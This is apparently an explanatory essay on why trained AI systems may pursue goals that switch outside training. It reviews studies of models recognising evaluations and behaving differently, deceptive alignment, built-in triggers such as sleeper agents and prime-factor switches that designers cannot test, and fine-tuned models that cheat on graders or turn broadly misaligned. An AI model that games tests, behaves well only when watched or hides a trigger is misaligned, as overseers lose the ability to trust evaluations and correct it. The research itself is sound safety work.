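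Li and colleagues measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured a model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

Li and colleagues summarize the results using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in which the best results were 0.83 overall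 and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

These figures come from asking models directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. Among real conversations, every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. A model may therefore label something a test partly because of its writing style.

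Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six models for signs that they recognise when they are being evaluated. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the network's internal activity between the two gives a direction, and any new prompt can be scored by its position along that direction. At the best layer of each network, these scores separated real chats from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

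The models seldom mentioned suspecting a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty test, and another model checked the answers for signs that the writer suspected a test. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. A question's internal score was also a very weak predictor of whether the answer would mention a test.

In the two models whose earlier training stages the researchers could examine, the distinction was already present after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and became clearer when the model learned from examples of good answers. So a model may learn to recognise tests without being rewarded for it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the internal distinction also becomes clearer with size, across 15 models ranging from 0.27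 billion to 70 billion parameters.

A drop in how often a model mentions tests is hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many but mentioned it less often.

### Recognition that changes behaviour

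Models have recognised tests without being asked. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions that Claude 3 Opus reasoned during an information-retrieval task that it was being tested, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood exactly what an alignment test was for.

How often this happens varies greatly between tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. But Li and colleagues cite other tests in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. The 1–2% and 20.6% rates also come from different models, so they don't show how much the rate rises during training. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence of that. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the report, the rate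 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a broader habit, metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. OpenAI's version of the post reports that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities. The increase appeared in games and ability tests as well as in alignment tests.

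Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.7 correctly concluded that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave. The model might have behaved well anyway, so experiments that alter recognition are more convincing. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding such awareness reduced it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

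Even a clear change in behaviour doesn't show that the goal has changed. The model's goal may be to avoid harm in tests and finish the task by any means elsewhere. But it could have a single goal, such as winning the approval of whoever is judging it, which requires good behaviour in tests and permits other behaviour when nobody is looking. Real work under obvious supervision would distinguish the two, because only the approval-seeking model would behave well there.

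Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. This doesn't mean it has acquired a new goal, any more than a person does by shooting someone in a video game.

### A switch that researchers built in

The cases above were unintended. In other experiments, researchers deliberately build a switch into a model, then test whether rewarding good behaviour in training removes it. These experiments don't measure how often such switches arise naturally.

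In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) began by teaching a small language model to imitate two characters responding to multiple-choice questions. Each question carried a label, A or B, that had no bearing on the answer. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. After this training, the model imitated each character about half the time.

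They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%. On questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model now nearly always answered as Alice. Training on B alone had the reverse effect. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

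Another version used years as labels and had three characters, who answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 mostly made the model act as the second character, and further training on questions from 2026 made it act as the third. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout. This was partly built in, since none of the characters answered questions from 2027, but the model could in principle have learned to answer questions from any year.

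Barzdukas and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Suppose a system acts on policy i with probability wᵢ and this policy earns rᵢ on average in training. Let J be the average reward of the whole mixture. If training adjusts only the probabilities, the score that determines wᵢ changes at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − J).

Policies that earn less than the best possible reward eventually disappear. When two policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with the higher probability becomes more likely still, and the gap in probability between them grows.

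For example, suppose a mouse has probability 0.5 of always seeking the cheese, 0.3 of seeking the cheese until 2027 and the corner afterwards, and 0.2 of wandering aimlessly. In 2026, the first two policies earn 1 and the third earns 0, so the expected reward J is 0.8. The first policy's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and the second's at 0.06, so the mouse becomes more likely to have the intended goal, even though both policies earn the same reward. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the same training would favour the policy that switches to the corner.

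The labels in these experiments are much easier to detect than most signs of deployment, and refusing to answer is a very simple behaviour to switch to. Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions "deliberately simple and artificial" and offer them as proof that such failures can happen.

### Signs that no trainer can produce

Designers could try to make training indistinguishable from deployment to any policy. Even an imperfect imitation helps. If a mouse switches to going to the corner whenever its surroundings look like deployment, and 10% of training levels look that way to it, it will lose reward in those levels. They then serve as distinguishing levels, and 10% was enough for plain randomization to work in all three of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid worlds. Training does not penalize a policy for this switch if it never mistakes a training level for deployment.

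A good imitation is hard to make. One method takes real conversations and has the model under test rewrite the last reply, so that the conversation looks like its own work. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation this way. The identity of the original writer still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in scores, and this share did not fall steadily as they replaced more messages.

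Designers can't imitate every sign that a policy might respond to. Checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 is easy, but finding the two factors from the product takes some trial and error. For a suitably chosen number N with 617 digits, a computer can still check the two prime factors in an instant, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Suppose a mouse's goal is to reach the cheese unless the prime factors of N are written on the wall, in which case it goes to the corner. Designers who don't know the factors can't build a maze that displays them.

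Developers could write random numbers on the walls, so that the training distribution would include a maze with the factors of N on a sign, but the chance of drawing that maze would be less than one in 10³⁰⁰. An adversary that searches for levels with high regret would do no better, because it would also have to factor N. The sign might still appear in deployment if someone finds the factors by a new method.

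There is no particular reason to expect a goal that depends on prime factors, but the example shows that even designers with unlimited skill at building mazes can't test a policy's response to every possible sign. More ordinary signs are also hard to fake, though less so. A system could check whether a year's worth of news from many sources is consistent, but designers would find it very hard to write next year's news convincingly. A model that reads such news may also recognise that the date is later than anything in its training, even if no article mentions the year.

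Designers may not need the factors if they can act on the network directly. Some activity in the mouse's network must register that the factors are correct. If designers could find it, they could switch it on in an ordinary maze and see where the mouse goes. Heidari and colleagues did something similar when they pushed models' internal activity in an "AI evaluator" direction, which made the models mention tests more often. But they found that direction by writing prompts that did and did not mention an evaluator. Designers can't write such pairs for a sign they haven't thought of, and for the factors of N they could write only the prompt without the correct factors.

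### Why a policy would act on what it recognises

The ability to recognise deployment does not explain why a policy would link a sign of deployment to a second goal. The robot hand could infer the size of its cube, but it kept turning the cube. To have an environment-conditional goal, a policy must recognise the environment, have a second goal, and link the two. If the sign of deployment never appears in training, training never rewards that link.

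This is a good reason not to treat measurements of recognition as measurements of danger. The point is less reassuring when training rewards different things in settings a model can tell apart. Suppose designers reward caution in safety tests and reward finishing the job in all other tasks. A model that is cautious in tests and finishes the job whatever the consequences elsewhere earns full reward, and training has taught it both goals and when to pursue each. Barzdukas and colleagues cite a post by Ryan Greenblatt and Alexa Pan (2025), who argue that training on alignment tests seems to have caused Claude Sonnet 4.5 to game such tests.

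Randomization can help with this problem. Designers can put decisions that call for caution into ordinary work tasks, and reward the model for finishing harmless jobs in settings that look like safety tests. The setting then no longer predicts what earns reward, so a model that relies on it does worse.

The motive could also come from a goal the system already has. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a system with a goal other than the one its designers intended understands that training would change that goal, so it behaves as they want until it believes training is over. Like the driver, it has one goal throughout and uses recognition to decide when to act on it. More varied training would not give it that goal, but could make it better at recognising when it is no longer in training.

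## What an environment-conditional goal costs a neural network

When two goals earn the same reward at every training step, training may still favor the simpler one. "Reach the cheese until the end of 2026 and the corner from then on" takes longer to write down than "reach the cheese". How much this counts against the longer goal depends on how much a neural network would have to learn to pursue it, beyond what it has already learned.

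### Counting the extra bits

The description length of a goal is the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed language, such as a programming language. One way to express a preference for simple goals is a prior probability that halves with each extra bit:

P(G) = c × 2^(−L(G)).

Here L(G) is the description length of the goal G, and c is the same number for all goals.

An environment-conditional goal includes the plain goal and adds a test, a second goal and a switch between the two goals. Suppose the test and the switch together take 15 bits and the second goal takes 10. The conditional goal is 25 bits longer, so its prior probability is lower by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Since both goals fit the training equally well, more training levels don't change these odds.

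This prior assigns an even lower probability to a goal that depends on the prime factors of a 617-digit number. Unless the number has a shorter description, the goal's description has to spell it out, which takes about 2,000 bits. Designers can't build a maze that tests for this goal, but if networks followed the prior, the goal would be so unlikely that designers would hardly need to test for it.

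Training on more levels discourages memorization. Suppose a route through a maze has 20 steps, each in one of four directions. Each route takes 40 bits to write down, so 1,000 memorized routes take 40,000 bits. If a general method for solving mazes takes 20,000 bits, it is shorter than the list of routes once there are more than 500 mazes. This fits the CoinRun results, in which agents largely memorized 100 levels but learned a general skill from 16,000. The test for the date, however, takes the same few bits whether the mouse trains on 500 mazes or 5 million. Extra levels discourage a conditional goal only if they vary the feature it tests.

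### A million variants

The factor of 33 million applies to a single conditional goal. The mouse could also switch goals in 2028, or in mazes wider than 25 squares, and it could switch to a different place or object. Designers want to know how likely the mouse is to have any such goal, so they need the total weight of all the variants.

Suppose 5 of the 15 bits indicate that the goal has a switch, and the other 10 specify the test. Those 10 bits can specify 1,024 different tests, and the 10 bits for the second goal can specify 1,024 different goals. This makes 1,048,576 conditional goals, each with 1/33,554,432 of the plain goal's weight. Together they have 1/32 of its weight, so the odds are 32 to one against the network having any conditional goal, compared with about 33 million to one against a particular one.

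The bits that specify the test and the second goal have dropped out of the total, leaving only the 5 bits for the switch. This doesn't depend on the round numbers. In a language where no complete description is the beginning of another, a theorem called Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. The weight of all goals with one switch, relative to the plain goal, is therefore

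2^(−s) × Σ 2^(−length of test) × Σ 2^(−length of second goal) ≤ 2^(−s),

where s is the number of bits for the switch. There are many more long tests than short ones, but they can't raise the total above this limit.

The total also includes many goals that would do no harm. Some switch to a goal that hardly differs from the first, and others have a test that no situation will meet. Training eliminates others by varying the feature they test, which makes the second goal lose reward. If only 1% of the weight belongs to goals that depend on a training constant and will cause trouble in deployment, their total weight is 1/3,200 rather than 1/32. Randomization and simplicity can work together, since randomization rules out the tests it covers and simplicity makes the others less likely.

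However, the result depends heavily on how many bits the switch takes. If it takes 1 bit instead of 5, the upper limit rises from 1/32 to 1/2. The number 5 was made up for this example, and no theory gives the right number for a neural network.

### Parts the network already has

The test in a conditional goal may be very complicated. Judging whether a report from next year is genuine, for example, requires knowing a language and a great deal about the world. A language model needs that knowledge for its ordinary work whichever goal it has, so the knowledge adds equally to both description lengths and doesn't affect their difference. If the conditional goal had to include the knowledge itself, its prior probability would be negligible.

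The conditional goal then only has to specify which of the features the network already represents is its test. Picking one of 1,000 features takes about 10 bits, and picking one of a million takes about 20, however complicated the feature is. The same applies to the second goal. A mouse that uses corners to find its way already represents corners, and many language models already represent the difference between an evaluation and real use.

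A more capable system has more such features, so it could have many conditional goals that a simple maze agent could not. The intended goal may also become easier to represent, because the system can use a concept it already has, like "what the designers want", instead of building it from parts. Greater capability therefore doesn't clearly favour either kind of goal.

### What "simple" can mean

Description length depends on the language. In a language where "chorner" means the cheese until the end of 2026 and the corner from then on, and "corneese" means the reverse, "reach the chorner" is a short description, while the ordinary goal of reaching the cheese becomes "reach the chorner until the end of 2026 and the corneese from then on". The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with the invented colour words "grue" and "bleen". Translating between two general-purpose programming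 languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily be larger than 25, so a difference of 25 bits between two goals means little until we know which language suits a neural network.

One candidate is the network's own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez et al., 2018) studies which function the network computes at each setting of its parameters. Many settings can give the same function, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues expect simple functions to have the largest shares of the settings. A function with a share p of all settings has a description length of −log₂ p bits. Suppose that a link between a test and a second goal works only if five particular weights each fall within a certain 1/32 of their usual range. Only one setting in 32⁵, or 2²⁵, meets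 this condition, which again makes 25 bits.

Training doesn't pick settings at random, so a function that a large share of settings produce isn't necessarily likely to be learned. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) define the probability that an optimiser finds a given function. This probability reflects the size of the function's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training leads to it. Work of this kind has found that a function's probability under training is fairly similar to its probability under random sampling.

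Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, doubt that real training samples exactly in proportion to these shares. They consider it more plausible that the shares determine which region of good settings training ends up in. To measure such a region, they start from a trained network and move its parameters in random directions until its behaviour changes by a set amount. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate that random sampling would hit the region once in 10^360,000,000 attempts, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. They don't know how accurate such estimates are, so the method is far too imprecise to detect a difference of 25 bits.

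It can detect larger differences. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which they trained to do well on its training images and badly on a held-out set. The poisoned network occupied a smaller region, so it had a longer description length. They could detect this using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike. The result suggests that working in training and failing elsewhere does add to a network's description length. But a network that fails on a particular set of images may have to memorize a lot about them, which could add far more than one short test would.

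A third measure is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Many designers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If a switch never affects behaviour in training, no reward counteracts this shrinking. If each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000, the weight falls to 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps and below 0.01% after a million. Long training could therefore erase an unused switch, unless its weights are also useful for something else.

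Scherlis and Belrose relate norm to parameter share with a formula in which description length falls as a region gets larger and rises as its weights get further from zero. If the starting weights are normally distributed around zero, a weight three standard deviations out takes about 6.5 more bits to describe than a weight at zero, so four such weights would add about 26 bits.

Finally, a solution can be simple in that it needs little computation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" (2002) favours descriptions that run quickly. By this measure, a conditional goal is less simple than an unconditional one if the system has to run its test at every step, including millions of training steps on which the answer never changes. A neural network of fixed size usually takes the same time per step anyway, but the test uses units that could do other work. If the network already computes the test for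 another purpose, the conditional goal needs almost no extra units.

These measures can give different rankings. A table of memorized answers is long but quick to use, while a program that searches for each answer may be short but slow.

### Simplicity and deceptive goals

A deceptively aligned system needs no second goal, because it behaves well in training only to protect the goal it already has. It decides when to behave well by planning instead of using a switch, so the count of 25 bits doesn't apply.

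Evan Hubinger, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), argues that simplicity favours such systems. He assumes that training is demanding enough that every successful model fully understands what the designers want. For instance, they have already moved the coin in CoinRun, so the model knows that the coin matters. He then compares three kinds of model that would do equally well in training:

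- The first has the designers' goal built in.
- The second aims at whatever the designers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is.
- The third wants something else, and uses the same knowledge to appear well behaved.

Hubinger divides each model's description into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal. If the first two parts are equally long in all three models, only the goal makes one description longer than another. The designers' goal may take many bits to specify, and even a precise pointer to it takes some. The deceptive model can have almost any goal that extends beyond training, including one with a very short description. Hubinger concludes that a preference for short descriptions favours the deceptive model. A preference for fast computation would favour the other two, but he doubts that a training method with a strong preference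 for speed would be competitive.

One objection is that the deceptive model must also locate the designers' goal within its knowledge, or it couldn't do well in training. Suppose this pointer takes 20 bits and the model's own goal takes 10. The deceptive model then needs 30 bits, while the second kind of model needs only the 20-bit pointer. Hubinger's conclusion would still hold if a good planner could work out what training rewards without a stored pointer. The disagreement is therefore about whether deceptive behaviour needs extra machinery or follows from the ability to plan.

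The argument also assumes that training ends at the simplest solution regardless of the path it takes. Hubinger considers the alternative, which he calls high path dependence. He cites as evidence for it language models that sometimes gave very different results on new tasks after separate fine-tuning runs on the same data. The evidence he cites against it is networks that performed poorly on arithmetic for a long time before learning the exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects deception in both cases, and he says the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood. Agent-439 learned an unusual goal from the same procedure as 511 other agents, which shows that the path can matter even in a small maze.

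Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher who examined these arguments in 2023, focuses on how many parameters a goal takes up, since training has to use them sparingly. He warns against treating "simpler" as a synonym for "more probable". If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is Mr Smith", but that doesn't show it takes fewer parameters to represent. If simplicity is measured in parameters, a prior that halves a goal's probability with each extra bit needed to describe it is a hypothesis about networks that experiments could refute.

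### How much the number of goals matters

Some arguments for expecting the wrong goal don't use description length. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. Applied to deception, the argument is that a deceptive system could have any of a huge number of goals, while an honest system's goal has to be close to the intended one, so there are more possible deceptive systems and training is more likely to produce one.

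Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith set out because, by the same reasoning, neural networks should almost never work on new data. A network could fit its training photographs perfectly and still label 1,000 new photographs as cows or camels in any of 2^1,000 ways, only one of which is entirely correct. Yet trained networks often label new photographs well, so counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training produces.

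Defenders of Carlsmith reply that he explains the strict version of the argument without endorsing it. He says that nobody can treat all goals as equally likely without knowing more about what networks tend to learn. He gives some weight to a looser version, in which the many ways to get a deceptive system are a reason to take the possibility seriously. Another reply is that the comparison with photographs benefits from hindsight. Researchers found methods that work on new data by trying many and discarding those that failed visible tests. They don't yet have such methods for deception, and a deceptive system might pass the tests.

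Counting the million conditional goals and the plain goal equally makes a conditional goal a million times more likely than the plain one, while weighting them by length makes it 32 times less likely. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that the count means little without the weights. But the number of variants still matters, because it lowers the odds against a conditional goal from 33 million to 1 down to 32 to 1.

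In Langosco and colleagues' experiments with small agents, the wrong goals the agents learned, such as reaching the corner, were all short to describe, which supports giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions.

### What fine-tuned language models learn

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small set of examples. If every example gives reckless financial advice, "give reckless advice about money" and "give reckless advice" fit the examples equally well. The first is a conditional solution, because the model has to recognise financial questions and behave as before on all others.

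Models often learn something closer to the second. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model learned to write insecure code and then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to make training find a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules. No run caused clearly less misalignment on other topics than another run while fitting the training examples at least as well. They also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the general solution was easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Both findings fit the idea that a solution is harder to learn if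 it includes a test for when to apply. But changing the learning-rate schedule is a limited way to search for narrower solutions, and Zhang and colleagues accept that all their runs may have ended in the same region of parameter space.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a behaviour spreads for a given amount learned. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on these and other topics. If p is the rate on the training topic and q the rate on another topic, their results roughly follow

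Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is a function that stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The slope β shows how quickly unsafe answers on the other topic increase as the model learns the trained behaviour. For each pair of topics, much the same line fitted models of different sizes and from different developers.

These experiments also tested weight decay and restricting training to changes that a few numbers can describe, which are two of the usual ways to keep a solution simple. In the model examined most closely, neither changed the slope for any pair of topics by more than 0.13. At least here, a stronger preference for small or simple changes didn't shift the balance between narrow and broad solutions.

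The choice of which layers to train mattered more. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. But excessive flattery spread almost completely in both cases.

A system prompt, a fixed instruction at the start of every conversation, can also act as the test. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on programming tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", then tested them under this prompt and others. They also penalised some models during training for departing from their original behaviour when there was no system prompt. The table shows how often the models cheated.

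| Model | Training | Training prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With penalty | 86.7% | 24.5% |

Both models could learn to cheat mainly under the training prompt, with little or no reduction in how often they cheated there. Ordinary training didn't produce this behavior, although the training examples were consistent with it.

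Under some other prompts, however, ordinary training did produce narrow behaviour. Before each training run, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the prompt changed the network's internal activity compared with no prompt. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, larger changes were associated with narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When behaviour stayed narrow, it depended more on the network's internal activity at the words of the prompt. We would expect this if a conditional solution is easier to learn when the network's internal activity already distinguishes the context strongly.

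Earlier training also affects how narrowly a model learns a behavior. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under various prompts and measured narrowness, the difference between how often it did so under the training prompt and under others. Narrowness averaged 63.5 percentage points, but only 4.8 if the model had first learned to mention goblins with no prompt, even though the examples used in the prompted training were the same in both cases.

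The training examples in these experiments fit both a narrow and a broad solution. Dubiński and colleagues studied data that favour behaviour that depends on context. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which fish dishes contained poison and all other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned.

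The examples taught the model to poison fish dishes, but not how to misbehave in conversations about boredom or money. The model seems to have linked a feature it already recognised to a broad kind of misbehaviour it could already produce. Dubiński and colleagues explain their results by splitting the effect of fine-tuning into a general change in behaviour and a change that depends on context. Adding good examples reduces the general change but can leave the context-dependent one in place.

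The triggers can be hard to guess. In another of their experiments, a model that learned to answer as Hitler under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" could also do so under the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A network may therefore learn a looser test than its designers would write down.

Two papers give reasons to be cautious about this whole line of work. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment is very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. When models in that study trained on good examples, they seemed to recover almost immediately, mostly because of the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

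### From fine-tuning to long training

The contexts in these experiments are topics and prompts, which varied widely in the models' earlier training. A model trained on text about both fish and chicken can tell them apart before fine-tuning. Its earlier training contains no contrast between 2026 and 2027, or between simulated and real disasters that it caused. It may be able to represent these differences anyway, but the fine-tuning results don't show how hard it would be to link one of them to a goal.

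Fine-tuning is also brief. A much longer run gives weight decay more time to remove an unused switch, but it also gives training more time to connect the switch to weights the network depends on. Once a switch exists, it can survive considerable further training. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment with "sleeper agents", models in which researchers deliberately built a trigger for harmful behaviour. Under some conditions, the trigger still worked after further supervised training, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial examples.

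Most of the experiments trained models on examples, whereas goal misgeneralization usually concerns systems trained by reward. Zhao and colleagues did test reinforcement learning, on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool. After training under one prompt, Qwen3-4B cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. The cheating again spread beyond the training prompt, but the test covered only one small model and one easy way to cheat. Giving bad advice or cheating on a single task is also much simpler than competently pursuing a goal over many steps.

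Researchers could directly measure how often agents learn conditional goals by training many agents with some feature held constant, then changing the feature and counting how many switch goals. If 1 in 32 agents learned a conditional goal, a hundred agents would include about three. If only 1 in 3,200 did, researchers would need about 9,600 agents for a 95% chance of producing even one. Training that many would take one graphics processor about nine months at 40 minutes per agent, the training time in the small maze experiments. The same test on large language models would require far too much computation.

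## Training on deployment data as it arrives

Online training continues during deployment, using new situations as they arrive. Suppose a mouse will switch to going to the corner in 2027. No maze built in 2026 can reveal this, but in the first maze of January 2027 the mouse will walk to the corner and get no reward. If training is still running, the learning algorithm will then change the mouse's policy. Because this training happens with the real date, the real number of copies in use and real consequences, the designers don't have to simulate these, or even think of a feature before it changes.

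The drawback is that the mouse has to make the mistake before online training can correct its goal. Designers who randomize hope to correct the goal before it does any harm, while those who rely on online training can hope only that the mistakes will be few and minor.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the mouse faces one maze a day and must choose between the cheese and the corner. The designers then tell the learning algorithm which choice was right. The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate goals that includes the intended one, and each candidate specifies the right choice in every possible maze. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies learners that respond to one example at a time like this. The lecture notes *Online Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) prove bounds on how many mistakes such learners can make.

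One method keeps every candidate that fits all the feedback so far and follows the majority. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the algorithm drops them. If it starts with N candidates and makes M mistakes, at most N/2^M are left. The intended goal always survives, so N/2^M is at least 1, and therefore

M ≤ log₂ N.

With 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates, the mouse makes at most 20 mistakes, however long it stays in use. This holds even if an adversary chooses each maze after watching the mouse.

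A learner that follows one arbitrary candidate until it errs, then switches to another that still fits, can make N − 1 mistakes. Suppose each of the 1,048,575 wrong goals sends the mouse to the corner on one day, a different day for each goal, and to the cheese on all others. An unlucky learner starts with the goal that is wrong on day one, replaces it with the goal that is wrong on day two, and so on, making a mistake every day for about 2,870 years. A learner that followed the majority of candidates would make no mistakes in this example, because only one candidate sends the mouse to the corner on any given day.

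The order in which a learner tries candidates therefore matters a great deal. Shalev-Shwartz proves that, with N candidates, a learner that each day draws one at random from those that still fit makes at most ln N mistakes in expectation, which is about 14 for a million candidates.

### One network instead of a vote

A trained network is more like the learner that follows a single candidate. It has one policy, and the other goals that would have fitted its training don't affect what it does. When it makes a mistake, training adjusts its weights until it does better on mazes like that one, but many goals may still fit, and the feedback doesn't determine which of them it will have next. A mouse corrected on 1 January might learn to seek the cheese all year, or only in January.

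Inductive bias can make the number of mistakes much smaller than the worst case. The proof for random draws also works if the learner draws from the remaining candidates in proportion to fixed weights. If the intended goal starts with a share p of the total weight, the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(1/p). This limit is about 0.03 if the odds in favour of the intended goal are 32 to one, as in the invented example of description lengths. Even if the bias favours other goals so strongly that p is one in a million, the limit is only about 14.

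Training a real network, though, adjusts its existing weights a little at a time rather than drawing a new goal after each mistake. If a mouse has pursued the corner for a year, its next goal may therefore be another one close to the corner.

Designers could get closer to a majority vote by training many networks with different random seeds. This would help with a rare goal like Agent-439's, but not with a proxy that most of the networks prefer. For example, if most of the mice seek the corner, the majority would vote for the corner.

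The bound also depends on the list being finite. Suppose the right choice is the cheese in mazes narrower than some threshold and the corner in wider ones, and the threshold can be any real number. An adversary can keep picking a width between the known cheese mazes and the known corner mazes and declaring the learner's choice wrong, so the mistakes never end. The Littlestone dimension of the list is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite here, but it would be 10 with only 1,024 possible thresholds. A threshold in time is easier to learn because dates arrive in order. A learner that repeats yesterday's right answer errs only once, on the day of the change.

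Shalev-Shwartz notes that a learner that makes few mistakes has not necessarily found the right hypothesis. The same is true in Amin and colleagues' repeated tasks. On any given day, the goal "the cheese until tonight and the corner from tomorrow" fits everything the mouse has done. Designers who stop giving feedback after a year without mistakes are in the same position as designers who trained only in 2026.

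### Feedback that is missing or wrong

The majority method needs correct feedback. A single wrong correction removes the intended goal from the list for good. An algorithm called Weighted Majority avoids this by reducing the weight of each candidate that errs instead of dropping it. The learner then draws a candidate in proportion to its weight. Over T choices, the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

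√(0.5 × T × ln N).

For a million candidates and 10,000 choices, the excess is at most about 263, and each error reduces a candidate's weight by about 5%. The excess grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the extra mistakes become rarer over time.

Online training works well when the errors in the feedback are random. But if an evaluator makes the same mistake on every case of a certain kind, a candidate goal that matches the evaluator's judgments fits the feedback better than the intended goal does, and the algorithm gradually shifts its weight to that candidate. Online training therefore does not resolve the ambiguity between a state and its signal.

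Sometimes no feedback arrives, or it comes too late. It may take thirty years to find out whether an assistant's pension advice was good. Even without rewards, designers can use deployment data to discover that two goals now favor different actions, as Armstrong and colleagues did with CoinRun levels in which the coin had moved. But someone then has to say which goal is right.

### The low-stakes condition

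Whether a few mistakes are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. *Low stakes alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This rules out situations in which an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources from people.

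He also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that a single decision can cost, and k the delay, in decisions, before training can use new data. The cost of a decision includes all its later effects, on the assumption that the system behaves as intended from then on. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that has the intended goal throughout, within

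O(ρk√T).

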